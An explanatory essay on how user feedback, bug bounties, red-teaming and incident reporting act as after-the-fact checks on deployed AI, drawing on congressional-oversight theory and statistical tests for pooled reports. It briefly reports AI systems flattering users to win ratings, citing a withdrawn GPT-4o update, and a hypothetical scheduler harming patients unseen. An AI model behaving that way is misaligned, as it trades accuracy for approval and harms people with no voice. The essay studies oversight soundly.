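# User Reports, Bug Bounties and Incident Reporting as After-the-Fact Checks on AI Behavior

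## Who can report on a deployed AI system, and why it matters

A reporting channel is any way for people outside an AI system's development team to report the system's behavior to someone with the power to act on it. The four main channels are user feedback, bug bounties, external red-teaming and incident reporting. They matter most after deployment, when people who did not build the system have begun to rely on it, and they mainly check decisions already made.

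Such a check is needed because people often approve an AI system's work without reviewing all of it. Suppose a clinic manager has an AI system draft each month's appointment schedule. The manager reads a page or two, sees nothing strange and approves it. Checking every line against the alternatives would take longer than writing the schedule by hand, and the clinic bought the system to save that time. If the draft schedules some follow-up visits later than the patients need them, the manager will probably find out only if a patient calls.

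Political scientists have studied for decades how legislatures oversee government agencies. Many argue that a legislature can control an agency it barely watches, because the people the agency harms will complain. Whether the manager of an AI system can likewise rely on complaints instead of close monitoring depends on who is in a position to complain.

### Delegation and two kinds of oversight

In *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), McCubbins, Noll and Weingast start from principal-agent theory to explain why the US Congress writes such elaborate procedures for its agencies. In this theory, a principal arranges for an agent to do something that benefits the principal but is costly to the agent, and the principal cannot enforce the agent's promise to do it well both perfectly and at no cost. For example, a homeowner who hires a plumber can see that the tap runs but cannot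 see the joint behind the wall. In the clinic, the manager is the principal and the AI system is the agent. The fit is loose, since it is unclear what "costly to the agent" would mean for software, but there is still a gap between what the manager wants and what the manager can check.

The textbook remedy is to reward results and monitor the agent's work. Monitoring takes up the time of officials and their staff, but some methods take less than others. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) named the two main forms of oversight "police patrols" and "fire alarms", terms still used today. In a police patrol, the principal (or someone the principal appoints) inspects the agent's work without waiting for a complaint. In a fire alarm, the principal relies on affected third parties to watch the agent and steps in when one of them complains. For example, a professor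 overseeing a teaching assistant's grading could re-mark a sample of papers (a police patrol) or wait for students to dispute their grades (a fire alarm).

The alarm is attractive because other people do the monitoring. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, describe it as giving the boss reliable notice of bad performance with little or no effort. They add that it may deter bad behavior, since an agent who expects complaints may behave better to begin with. Wikisum's *McCubbins and Schwartz*, an archived set of graduate students' reading notes, gives another advantage. Legislatures state their goals vaguely, so a violation can be hard to recognize until a third party objects. This applies to AI systems too, because users often give them instructions no more exact than "make a fair schedule."

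Cameron and Gordon also use students as an example of what can go wrong. Students complain about grades that are unexpectedly low but not about grades that are unexpectedly high, so their complaints never expose an overgenerous teaching assistant. If an AI system approved too many refunds or praised weak work, its errors would also go unreported, because the people best placed to notice them would benefit from them.

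Ex ante control means constraints the principal sets before the agent decides, such as an employer's spending cap on a company card. Ex post control means correction or punishment afterward, as when the employer reads the statement at the end of the month and demands money back. McCubbins and colleagues thought ex ante control was more dependable, partly because a later correction generally will not restore the bargain that the agent broke. Their examples include formal rulemaking, in which an agency must announce that it is considering a change, invite comments, hold a hearing and record its reasons before the new rule takes effect. This gives the people who stand to lose a warning while the old rule is still in force.

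Deck-stacking is a form of ex ante control in which the principal designs procedures that give chosen groups more influence over the agent's later decisions. An apartment building that requires the neighbors' signatures for any renovation has stacked the deck for the neighbors before anyone proposes one. McCubbins and colleagues give the burden of proof as an example. As they described American law at the time, a drug maker had to prove a product safe before selling it, while a chemical could be sold unless somebody proved it dangerous. Who bears that burden affects how much influence chemical companies and environmentalists have, even when the scientific evidence is the same.

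### What makes a group a constituency

Fire-alarm oversight depends on a constituency, meaning a group that an agent's decisions affect and that can notice them, complain, and get someone with power to respond. Many people are harmed by decisions without belonging to such a group. A group must meet four conditions to serve as a constituency.

To report a decision, a group has to be able to observe it, and it is much easier to feel the effect of a decision than to recognize that one was made. A patient at a clinic sees their own appointment date but not the schedule or the other patients whose visits were also delayed, so they can't tell a systematic fault from bad luck.

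The group also has to know whom to tell, and even specialists have trouble with this. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 systems for reporting problems with AI and draws on consultations with 49 experts from 32 organizations. Many of the AI flaw researchers consulted did not know what reporting options existed, including those at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers. Developers often keep two or three separate email addresses for different kinds of report. As a result, people post many jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own safety rules) on social media instead of reporting them to the company that could fix them. A patient with a misplaced appointment has far less information than these researchers about where to report it.

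Reporting a flaw can also be burdensome. The forms that Longpre and colleagues compared had between 7 and 53 fields, and only 3 of the 12 systems let a reporter stay anonymous. Recipients do not share reports with one another by default, so someone who finds a flaw common to several companies' models must write to each company separately. Some of the burden is justified, because although reporters wanted short forms, recipients wanted enough detail to act on, such as the model's version and whether the person reached it through a website or inside another company's product. A channel that is easy to use may therefore produce reports that are hard to act on.

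Finally, the group has to be able to get a response. McCubbins and colleagues argue that an alarm restrains an agency only if its overseers can undo what it did or punish it. Hall and Miler (2008) observed that scholars had explained the procedures of political control at length but knew far less about when individual legislators step in. Good procedures reduce the need for legislators to step in but don't remove it. At the clinic, a receptionist can move one appointment and the manager can reject the schedule, but only the developer can change how the system drafts schedules everywhere else. Whoever receives the complaint must also be able to check it. In their analysis of elections, Cameron and Gordon found that a challenger's warning about an incumbent can inform voters well if they can verify it with almost no effort, but that voters will often dismiss it as fake if they can't.

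### Why an AI planner starts without one

Government agencies start with constituencies largely because groups fight over the law that creates an agency, and the winners secure a role for themselves in its procedures. McCubbins and colleagues argue that legislators may not know which policies they will want in ten years, but they do know which interests should have a say. Legislators can even give an agency money to help poorly organized groups take part.

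When a firm starts using an AI planner, the plan goes from the system to the person who approves it, usually with no public notice or comment period. The people the plan affects may have nothing else in common, and they may not know that software played a part in the decision. They have no association to collect dues or employ a lawyer on their behalf.

The clinic's patients can complain to the clinic, and they can also turn to patient groups, unions and medical regulators. When an AI system is used inside an established institution, some of the groups that already deal with that institution can also raise problems with the system. But patients' complaints will be about the clinic, so someone there has to connect them to the scheduling system and then tell the developer, who may supply the same system to hundreds of other clinics. The developer is unlikely to hear about the problem unless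 there is a process for reporting it and someone is responsible for doing so.

### Four channels

User feedback is the simplest route. The person using the system presses a rating button or fills in a report form, and the message goes to the developer, who can adjust the model, block a kind of output or suspend an account. But only users can report this way, and a system can also affect people who don't use it. At the clinic, the user is the manager, who was content with the schedule, while the patients have no access to the button or form.

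A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of flaws that meet published conditions. Most reporters are security researchers, and they send their reports to the developer, often through a company that runs such programs for many clients. The developer can confirm the flaw, repair it and pay the finder. Unlike the complainants in the classic fire alarm model, bounty hunters look for flaws without waiting to be harmed, but they look for the ones that the published conditions reward.

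In external red-teaming, a developer recruits outsiders to look for harmful behavior. The testers report to the developer, who can retrain the model, restrict it or hold back a release. Of the four channels, this one is closest to a police patrol, because the developer appoints the inspectors and decides how much access they get. Testers can find problems that no member of the public would recognize, but this depends on the developer's willingness to look for them.

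Incident reporting collects accounts of things that have already gone wrong. Depending on the scheme, the reporter may be a victim, a journalist, a researcher or the company itself, and some laws now require companies to report. Reports may go to a public database, which can record and publish the event; a security coordination center, which can alert the companies concerned; or a regulator, which may be able to order a change.

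### What there is to report

The channels also differ in what they accept, so it helps to distinguish flaws, incidents and near misses. A flaw is a condition or behavior of an AI system that allows a violation of a safety, security or other policy, whether or not harm has occurred. An incident is a real event in which an AI system contributed to harm, loss or a policy violation. These two definitions closely follow those of Longpre and colleagues. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

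The clinic system's tendency to treat follow-up visits as low priority is a flaw, even if no patient is harmed. If a patient's condition worsens because a visit came six weeks late, that is an incident. If a nurse notices the date and moves the visit forward, that is a near miss. The developer is probably least likely to hear about this kind of event, since the nurse has solved the problem and nobody is angry.

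Where a report can go depends on whether it describes an incident or a vulnerability, a security term for a condition that may lead to an incident. In Longpre and colleagues' comparison, OpenAI's content-reporting form covers safety incidents, while its bounty form covers vulnerabilities. Someone who has noticed a worrying tendency that involves no victim or attacker may struggle to find a form that fits.

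### The scale of use

A very large number of people could observe a deployed AI system. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion in September. Its chatbot, ChatGPT, had alone passed that number by early December, up from more than 900 million in February, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item relaying Bloomberg's reporting.

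With so many users, somebody will run into almost any fault a system has, but reports of serious faults can be hard to pick out. If just one weekly user in a million received a seriously harmful answer, that would still be 1,200 people a week, scattered across the world and unaware of one another, and their reports would arrive among a great many complaints about trivial things. The user count also leaves out people who, like the patients, live with the results of a system that somebody else uses.

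### Five questions for any channel

The same five questions can be used to assess how much of a constituency's role a rating button or a legal duty to report can fill, even though the two have little in common as institutions.

1. Who can use the channel? It may be open to anyone, or only to customers, invited testers or people with the skill to write a technical report.
2. What can those people see? Some see a single answer or a single appointment, and others can examine the system's behavior across thousands of cases.
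3. How long does correction take? The lag runs from the start of the harm to its correction, and it includes the time people need to notice the problem, report it, recognize it as real and fix it.
4. Who must act on a report? The recipient may have a duty to respond, or only the option, and may lack the power to change the system.
5. Can anyone undo the harm? The clinic can rebook a late appointment in a minute, but the new date does not give back the weeks in which a disease went untreated.

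## What delegation theory predicts about complaints made after a decision

Relying on complaints has advantages besides saving the overseer's time. McCubbins points out in *Abdication or Delegation?* that a legislator who goes looking for trouble may find a problem no voter cares about, while one who waits for complaints hears about problems that matter to somebody and can take credit for fixing them. Waiting also takes less expertise. Judging a pesticide rule requires some toxicology, but responding to a complaint requires only enough information to tell whether the agency is serving the legislator's interests, and farmers and environmental groups will supply much of it.

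The people a decision affects may also know things the experts do not. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws lessons from administrative law for handing decisions to AI systems and gives this local knowledge as one reason for agencies to consult the public. A patient at the clinic knows that the last bus home leaves at four, but the scheduling system probably has no record of it.

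Fire alarms can even improve decisions that nobody complains about. Agency officials know that Congress can refuse to fund a proposal or cut back a program, and McCubbins argues that they adjust their decisions to what legislators will accept. A lack of complaints could therefore mean that the threat is working, or that nobody has noticed the problem.

The threat works only if the overseer can do something once a complaint arrives.

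### Why a valid complaint may not restore the old policy

McCubbins and colleagues doubt that overseers can rely on correcting an agency after it has acted, because several people have to agree to the correction and the agency's decision changes what each of them will accept. Their argument assumes that the overseers know exactly what the agency did, so better monitoring would not help.

In a simplified version, two doctors own the clinic, and both must agree to any change in the number of evening sessions it runs each month. One wants 0 and the other wants 10, and each prefers numbers closer to their own ideal. The clinic has been running 16, which is too many for both of them, and they settle on 5. They tell the scheduling system to schedule 5 sessions, and it schedules 7.

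The first doctor notices at once and asks to go back to 5. The second doctor refuses, because 7 is only three sessions short of 10, while the agreed number was five short. The complaint is valid, but the second doctor accepted 5 when the alternative was 16, and now the alternative is 7. For the same reason, the second doctor doesn't want to punish whoever supplied the system.

The first doctor could not get any number between 0 and 10 changed, because every change within that range leaves one of the two doctors worse off. (Economists call such outcomes Pareto optimal.) If the system scheduled 12 sessions, both doctors would want fewer, but they would not return to their original bargain of 5. The second doctor would rather keep 12 than accept anything below 8, so they would settle between 8 and 10. If the system had ignored the instruction completely and left the clinic at 16, they could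 agree on 5 again. In this model, a complete failure can therefore be easier to correct than a partial one.

McCubbins and colleagues make the argument in two dimensions, with the House, the Senate and the President in place of the doctors. Each can block new legislation, so an agency is safe from reversal as long as its policy stays inside the triangle formed by their preferred policies. As McCubbins later put it, the agency need only please one chamber or the president. Correction also becomes harder over time, because a new policy attracts supporters who will defend it.

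Their main example is air pollution. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1970, the courts read the law as requiring regulators to prevent "significant deterioration" of air that was already clean. McCubbins and colleagues argue that the law's supporters had not expected this and that Congress and the President disagreed too much to undo it. In 1977 Congress instead changed how the Environmental Protection Agency makes rules, requiring a fuller written record and a clearer statement of what the agency intended. These changes offered some protection against future surprises, but the requirement to protect clean air largely stayed in place.

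Asimow (1994), in *On Pressing McNollgast to the Limits*, questions this account of what procedures are for. He observes that Congress generally justifies such extra steps as a way to get more carefully considered rules, and does not mention protecting favored groups. He also doubts that ordinary rulemaking preserves the original bargain. Opponents of a law can comment on a proposed rule as freely as its supporters can, and when somebody raises an alarm, the legislators who respond are those in power at the time, who may not share the aims of those who passed the law. This second objection applies to complaints generally, because whoever receives one will judge it by their current interests, which may have changed since they gave the instruction.

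#### What changes when the parties deal with each other repeatedly

McCubbins and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the argument assumes a single round, in which the agency acts, the politicians respond and the game ends. They write that more complicated patterns can arise when the relationship is repeated. They do not work these out, but the doctors' case suggests one.

Suppose the system schedules 7 sessions in some months and 3 in others. The doctors could agree to reverse every departure from 5. The second doctor would give up two welcome sessions in a month with 7 in return for two more in a month with 3. If the two errors are equally common, the schedule is on average five sessions from the second doctor's ideal with or without the pact, so the benefit is a steadier schedule. McCubbins and colleagues assume that politicians value steadiness in the same way. They describe a similar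 bargain in Congress, where a single spending bill can forbid many agency actions at once, and each legislator gives up some changes they would have liked to block others they oppose.

The pact would break down if the system always erred toward more evenings, because the second doctor would gain every month by leaving the errors uncorrected. Repetition should therefore help more with random errors than with a consistent bias. This is an inference from the model. It matters for AI because a system that makes the same kind of decision thousands of times may well err in the same direction each time.

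There is some evidence that oversight after the fact changes what agencies do next. Feinstein argues in *Congress in the Administrative State* that congressional oversight significantly affects how agencies behave, even though Congress is poorly designed to provide it. This is compatible with the argument about the new status quo, because an agency can change its later behavior without anyone reversing the original decision.

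### When a complaint is believable

An overseer who can reverse a decision without anyone else's agreement still has to decide whether to believe the complaint. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) models this problem. An agency has proposed replacing an existing policy, and the overseer does not know whether the proposal is better or worse. An informed outsider tells the overseer which it is, but may be lying. There is a known chance that someone else will then reveal the truth. The overseer can also spend resources investigating before accepting or rejecting the proposal.

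Lupia and McCubbins found four things that can make the outsider's message informative. The overseer can learn more as each increases, and learns nothing if all four are absent. The simplest is a shared interest, since people who want what the overseer wants have little reason to mislead. Another is a penalty for lying, which need not be large or certain. Suppose a company would lose $1,000 if caught making a false complaint, and the chance of being caught is one in ten. The expected cost of lying is $100, so the company won't lie to gain less than that. An overseer who hears the complaint can conclude that it is either true or a lie worth more than $100 to the company.

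The chance of verification helps because a check may give the overseer the right answer directly, and because it makes lying riskier. An overseer can raise that chance by listening to rivals, who would gladly expose each other. People also reveal something when they take an action that costs them. In the model, an agency that pays to propose a change must expect the change to be more than trivial. McCubbins similarly argues that taking part in an agency's proceedings is expensive, so a group that complains this way shows that it takes the matter seriously.

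The believability of complaints also affects deterrence. According to Lupia and McCubbins, an agency has more reason to behave well when its overseer reverses harmful decisions and leaves good ones alone. If the overseer reverses every decision that draws a complaint, the agency learns to avoid complaints rather than to make good decisions.

In *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, a comment on this model, Bawn (1994) argues that shared interests will rarely help much in regulation. The groups that complain are usually those that gain or lose most from a rule, such as polluters and the people who suffer from pollution. Legislators answer to a mixture of constituents, and agencies face conflicting demands, so both tend to hold views between those of the groups. A complaint therefore usually comes from someone whose views are more extreme than the overseer's.

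A known bias is easier to deal with than an unknown one, however, and Bawn thinks Congress usually knows what such groups want. Cameron and Gordon give the example of the American civil engineers' trade association, which they say will always give the country's infrastructure a failing grade. Voters who cannot check the evidence learn nothing from that grade, though silence from the engineers might be good news. Audiences can also stop listening to complainants with extreme views. Cameron and Gordon describe a model of the courts in which a judge with extreme views dissents so often that the higher court stops paying attention.

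By these standards, a thumbs-down rating on a chatbot's answer is weak evidence. It takes a second, carries no penalty and comes from someone whose aims the developer may not know, so its value depends almost entirely on whether the developer can verify the complaint. A developer may be better able to do this than Congress. If it has kept the conversation, its staff can read the answer and run the same request again. That should show whether the system gave a wrong date, but not whether a plausible schedule harmed a patient six weeks later.

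A developer could make reports more believable by requiring more effort to submit them, but this would also change who reports. McCubbins describes how the US Consumer Product Safety Commission originally had to contract out the writing of its rules but couldn't afford the cost, so groups willing to pay for the drafting themselves took it on. A form with 53 fields, the longest in Longpre and colleagues' comparison, would probably have a similar effect. A security researcher might complete it as part of the job, while a patient with a late appointment would give up.

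### Why people stay silent about mistakes in their favor

Besides complaining without good reason, people may keep quiet about errors in their favor, a problem Prendergast (2003) examines in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*. Many officials decide whether somebody gets a benefit, such as a residence permit or approval for a medical procedure, that the applicant wants whether or not they qualify. Applicants who are wrongly approved won't complain, so an official who wants to avoid an investigation has a reason to approve people who should be refused.

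A numerical example shows how strong this temptation can be. Suppose an official judges cases correctly 80% of the time. The official's superiors investigate every complaint and impose a penalty whenever they find a mistake. An applicant arrives who seems unqualified.

- If the official refuses, there is a 20% chance that this is a mistake. The applicant will then complain and the official will pay the penalty, so the risk is 20%.
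- If the official approves, there is an 80% chance that this is a mistake, but nobody will complain. The official pays the penalty only if the superiors happen to check the case. If they check one approval in five, the risk is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%.

Approving is safer for the official, even though the official thinks it is probably wrong. The superiors in this example are checking at an efficient rate, given Prendergast's assumption that the cost of investigating rises with the square of how often they do it. If the official were honest, one approval in five would be mistaken, and the efficient rate would be to check one in five. With costs of this kind, efficient checking always gives an official who is less than perfectly accurate a reason to approve against their own judgment.

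The remedy is for superiors to ignore some valid complaints, which makes honest refusals less risky for the official, and to check more approvals than the number of mistakes among them would justify. For an official who is right 80% of the time, Prendergast's equations give investigation rates of about 95% for complaints and 24% for approvals. The adjustment is larger for less accurate officials. Just above 53% accuracy, superiors should leave about 30% of valid complaints uninvestigated, and below that level they do better if they stop trying to motivate the official. Under the same cost assumption, an organization that follows this policy investigates more often than one without the problem but corrects fewer mistakes.

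The paper's supporting evidence is mostly anecdotal. Prendergast cites a press report that American tax auditors sharply reduced their investigations because they feared for their jobs after Congress stepped up its oversight. The model also leaves out nuisance complaints. In it, investigations always reveal the truth and complaining takes a little effort, so nobody complains about a correct refusal. Chatbot users can complain about one with a single click. If developers treat those clicks as evidence of error, the pressure to please users is probably stronger than in Prendergast's model.

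Prendergast (2002), in *Consumers and Agency Problems*, found that client feedback improves decisions when clients want the same thing as the principal and can make them worse when they don't. When a user asks a chatbot for a train time, the user and the developer both want the right answer, so complaints about wrong times should make the system better. A user who asks whether a business plan is any good may prefer praise to accuracy, and complaints will then push the system toward praise. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model flatter users.

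Besides missing errors, holding an agent to account can make it behave worse. *Over-Accountability* (Gersen and Stephenson 2014) describes situations in which this happens because a rational but poorly informed principal rewards the wrong actions. In a version discussed by Cameron and Gordon, voters can see what a politician does but not what results from it, so the politician may take a popular action while knowing that it will fail. Many users of AI systems are in the same position as these voters, because they rate an answer or a plan before anyone knows how it turned out.

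### Whom a complaint about an AI system deters

An agency official who expects complaints can change a decision before making it. It is less clear who would do this with an AI system. Theories of congressional oversight do not cover software, so applying their argument to AI means inferring how a complaint would affect the developer, the organization using the system and the model itself.

The developer is the party most like an agency. Its staff can foresee complaints, which can lose it customers or attract a regulator's attention, so it has reason to test a system more carefully before release. But it has little to fear from complaints that never get past the clinic.

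Complaints can also make the organization using the system more careful. After a few angry calls, the clinic manager might read the whole schedule before approving it. This could be the fastest form of deterrence because it needs no new software, but reading it all uses up the time that the clinic bought the system to save.

A complaint alone does not change the model that produced the schedule. The model's behavior changes if the developer retrains it, or if the developer or the clinic gives it new instructions. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts more generally that the usual remedies for principal-agent problems will work on AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with limited human involvement. Incentives, monitoring and enforcement may be less effective when a system acts at great speed and scale and people cannot interpret its decisions.

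Caputo notes that people can sometimes correct a problem they find in an algorithm in a way that might not be possible with a human decision-maker. A developer can also send the same correction to every customer, so one good report from one clinic could improve the schedules of hundreds of others. Reprimanding one official, by contrast, may do little to change the habits of the rest.

But retraining can reproduce Prendergast's problem. If a developer trains a model to get better ratings, the training will favor answers that people do not complain about. Some of those answers will be correct and others will contain mistakes that users liked or failed to notice, and the developer cannot tell them apart from the ratings alone. This can happen even if the model does not fear complaints. Prendergast's remedy of having people check a sample of the answers that users were happy with would still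 make sense, but these checks are a form of police patrol and take up the time that fire alarms are supposed to save.

### Who can block a correction, and who has no say

The argument about the new status quo applies when more than one person must agree to a correction, as in the clinic with two owners. It may also apply to the developer, though less exactly. It does not apply if the clinic manager has full authority over the schedule, because nobody can block a return to the old one.

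Suppose the system gives follow-up visits low priority, which frees appointments for new patients. One clinic complains, but others have come to depend on the extra income. These clinics cannot formally veto the developer's decisions, but they can threaten to switch to a competitor, and the developer's sales staff may side with them. The longer the fault lasts, the more customers will have arranged their work around it. Users can also become attached to a model, as some did to GPT-4o, which led to protests when OpenAI replaced it in 2025.

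Unlike Congress, developers can often keep an earlier version of a system and put it back into service, which removes much of the technical difficulty of a correction. Somebody still has to decide to restore it, though, and the restored version will change only future schedules.

People who are affected by the system but do not use it are in the weakest position. In Prendergast's examples, the applicant who benefits from a mistake stays silent and the public is harmed. At the clinic, the manager who benefits from a full calendar also rates the system. If the developer changes the system in response to ratings, the system could end up serving managers better and patients worse while every measure of user satisfaction goes up.

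Nothing in the theory implies that a principal will mind when scattered groups go unheard. McCubbins observes that members of Congress do not suffer politically when such a group fails to take part in an agency's proceedings, because it is unlikely to become an electoral force. In this literature, fire alarms succeed if they serve the legislators who rely on them. By the same reasoning, a developer could have a reporting system that meets all its commercial needs and still hear nothing from the people its product harms most. Those people may include patients who never had a subscription and so cannot put pressure on the developer by cancelling.

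The theory does suggest that stacking the deck for these people before the decision takes effect would give them more influence. The clinic could text patients their proposed dates a week in advance and keep the old schedule in place until they reply. Patients would then be objecting to a proposal instead of trying to overturn a schedule that other people already rely on. Caputo similarly recommends that AI systems that help set rules be required to consider public comments and respond to them. Asimow's warning that each extra step in administrative procedure takes time and money also applies here. A week's notice may be reasonable for a monthly schedule, but it would defeat the purpose of a system that has to rebook patients within minutes when a doctor calls in sick.

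## How separate reports become evidence of a pattern

A patient who objects to a late appointment may get an earlier one, but the objection alone does not show that the scheduling system is faulty, because every schedule makes somebody wait. A fault would show up only as a pattern across many patients, such as patients who need follow-up visits having the longest waits.

A single report is sometimes enough to establish a fault. If a researcher reports a jailbreak, the developer can run the prompt again and see the flaw. Many faults, however, show only in how often something happens. Banks turn down creditworthy applicants for many reasons, so one refusal is weak evidence that a bank's algorithm treats a group unfairly. A refusal rate twice as high for that group's creditworthy members as for other creditworthy applicants would be much stronger evidence.

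### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose collecting individual reports about one system over time in order to find patterns and act on them. Their scheme has three parts:

- The evaluated system is the AI system that the reports are about.
- The affected population is everyone entitled to report on it, which can include people who never use it, such as patients or the relatives of a chatbot's users.
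- The administrator is the organization that collects and analyzes the reports. It may be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outsider such as a regulator or a charity.

First, people report specific experiences with the system. The administrator then combines the reports to work out how the system behaves, and certain results lead the administrator to act. The design has to include this last step. At the clinic, for example, the manager might commit to suspending automatic scheduling if complaints about follow-up visits passed a certain level.

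Who runs a reporting program affects what can be done about the reports. A developer can repair the system and check the reports against its own usage data, but it can also ignore the results or keep them private. An outside body sees little beyond the reports and cannot change the system, so it has to rely on publicity or the courts. A hospital is in between, since it can tell its doctors when not to use a product and press the supplier for changes.

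Dai and colleagues argue that existing channels do not meet this definition. Companies that run bug bounties usually resolve reports one at a time, without analyzing them together. Developers often conduct red-teaming before release, with testers they have chosen. Incident databases gather many reports, but these are mostly news stories about any AI system, so adding them up gives rough counts of different kinds of event rather than a description of how one system behaves. One entry, for example, was about the New Orleans police's decision to use banned facial-recognition software, not a particular error the software made. Dai and colleagues know of no public mechanism of the kind they propose in mainstream use for AI. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues make a similar proposal, modeled on how adverse events are reported in health care and transportation.

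Outsiders have tried something similar on a smaller scale. In 2020 and 2021, the Mozilla Foundation used a browser extension to collect reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendation algorithm was disproportionately responsible for them, and that the problem was worst for people who did not speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed the algorithm. FairFare, which pools ride-hailing drivers' pay records, had more success. Drivers used its figures to organize, and the figures influenced legislation.

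### Comparing shares of reports with shares of the population

Suppose a clinic receives 100 complaints about late appointments, 35 of them from patients over 70. Whether that is disproportionate depends on what share of the clinic's patients are over 70. If the share is 20%, their share of complaints is 1.75 times their share of patients.

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) builds a statistical test on this comparison. It tests whether each group's share of reports exceeds its share of the population by more than a chosen factor, β. A group can exceed β because the system harms its members more often, or because its members are quicker to complain. To separate these explanations, the paper defines the report-to-incidence ratio, ρ, as the probability that a person reports divided by the probability that a person experiences the harm. This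 ratio includes mistaken reports, so it is not quite the same as the reporting rate, which counts only people who were actually harmed.

The number of reports per person in any group equals the number of harms per person multiplied by the number of reports per harm. Dividing a group's figures by those for the whole population gives

share of reports ÷ share of population = relative risk × (ρ for the group ÷ ρ for everyone),

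where relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Suppose the group's ρ is at most b times the average, and its share of reports is at least β times its share of the population. Then its relative risk must be at least β/b. In the researchers' own example, β is 1.75 and b is 1.25, so the group experiences harm at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times as often as average.

We can check this with the clinic's figures. Suppose 500 of 10,000 patients (5%) get a harmfully late appointment and 100 of those 500 complain, so ρ is 0.2. The 2,000 patients over 70 send 35 of the complaints. If their ρ is 0.25, or 1.25 times the average, those 35 complaints correspond to 140 late appointments. That is 7% of the patients over 70, or 1.4 times the overall rate.

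The same test can also put a lower limit on how common the harm is within a group, given assumptions about how often harmed and unharmed people report. Suppose a group sends at least 1.5 times as many reports per person as the population does. If its unharmed members report at the population's average rate and its harmed members at twice that rate, at least half of the group must have experienced the harm.

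### Checking the reports as they arrive

An administrator who wants to catch a fault early will check the reports often, which raises the chance of a false alarm. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time someone runs it, twelve independent tests have a 46% chance of producing at least one. Monthly checks on a growing set of reports reuse earlier data, so the chance rises more slowly, but it still rises with each check. The administrator therefore needs a test that keeps the total chance of a false alarm below a fixed limit, however often anyone runs it.

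One test that Dai and colleagues used works like a series of bets. The administrator starts with an imaginary dollar for each group and bets, report by report, that the group is overrepresented by more than β. If it isn't, the bets are fair at best, so the chance that the dollar ever grows to $290 is at most 1 in 290. With 29 groups and an alarm set at $290, the chance of any false alarm is at most 29/290, or 10%.

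This protects against chance but not against a bad comparison. Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2022) measured both problems in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, using American health records from the 2009–10 swine flu vaccination campaign. They chose 93 medical outcomes that experts did not believe the vaccine could cause, such as a bruised toe, so any alarm would be false. They checked the data monthly for nine months, aiming for a false alarm rate of 5%. When they compared vaccinated patients with patients from the previous year, the rate was 28.0%, and bias in the comparison contributed more to the excess than the repeated checks did. Correcting for the repeated checks reduced the rate to 18.3%, and also correcting for the bias reduced it to 5.4%. When they compared each patient's health after vaccination with the same patient's health at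 other times, the rate was 4.3% without any correction.

### Vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues tried their tests on two problems that other researchers had already found, to see how many reports the tests would have needed to detect them. The first was myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle that COVID-19 vaccines can cause in young men. They used reports from the US government's Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which takes voluntary reports from patients and mandatory ones from manufacturers and health professionals. They took the population shares of 29 age and sex groups from federal vaccination figures.

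The researchers entered the reports in the order they had arrived. Every version of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after 34 to 111 reports, which would have been between February 22 and April 20, 2021. Boys aged 12 to 17 came next, after 241 to 612 reports, between May 8 and June 6. Regulators had opened vaccination to 12- to 15-year-olds only in May. The researchers had the benefit of hindsight, because they looked only at reports that mentioned myocarditis, but they suggest that an administrator could have learned where to look from case studies published in early 2021.

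The mortgage experiment was harder. Journalists at The Markup had found racial disparities in American mortgage approvals in 2019 that remained after they accounted for applicants' finances. The researchers took about 183,000 refused applications from three large lenders and counted a refusal as harmful if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. They sorted applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age. No applicant had filed a report, so the researchers simulated three patterns of reporting. For the betting test, the table gives averages over 100 random orderings.

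| Who reports | Reports needed, β = 1.2 | True relative risk of first group flagged | Reports needed, β = 1.8 | True relative risk of first group flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Every refused applicant | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The test raised an alarm soonest when most reports came from people with poor finances, whose refusals did not count as the harm in question. With a higher β, the test flagged more severely harmed groups but needed many times more reports. A faster test that controls errors only approximately did worse when β was 1.6 and most reports were unjustified. It raised an alarm after an average of 271 reports, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05.

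The mortgage problem needed more reports partly because the groups and the disparities were smaller. If the system harms two groups equally often and both are overrepresented in the reports by the same factor, the tests will usually find the larger group first, so harm to small minorities may take the longest to detect.

### How many people a fault harms before anyone acts

If it takes k reports to trigger action, and the reporting rate (the share of harmed people who report) is q, then about k/q people will be harmed before anyone acts. For illustration, with invented figures, if k is 50, which is within the range of the vaccine results, and q is 1%, the system will harm about 50/0.01 = 5,000 people. That takes five days if it harms 1,000 people a day.

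Wider use shortens the time it takes to collect enough reports to show a pattern, but it does not reduce the number of people harmed by then. If 1% of the people harmed file a report, a system that harms 10,000 people a day will reach 50 reports in half a day, and one that harms 10 a day will take 500 days, but each will have harmed about 5,000 people.

A pattern becomes visible much sooner when all the reports go to one place. Suppose 500 clinics use the same scheduling system, it harms 10 patients a day at each, and 1% of those patients complain. If the developer pools the complaints, it will have 50 after one day, when 5,000 patients have been harmed. If each clinic waits for 50 complaints of its own, that will take 500 days, and the system will have harmed 2.5 million patients.

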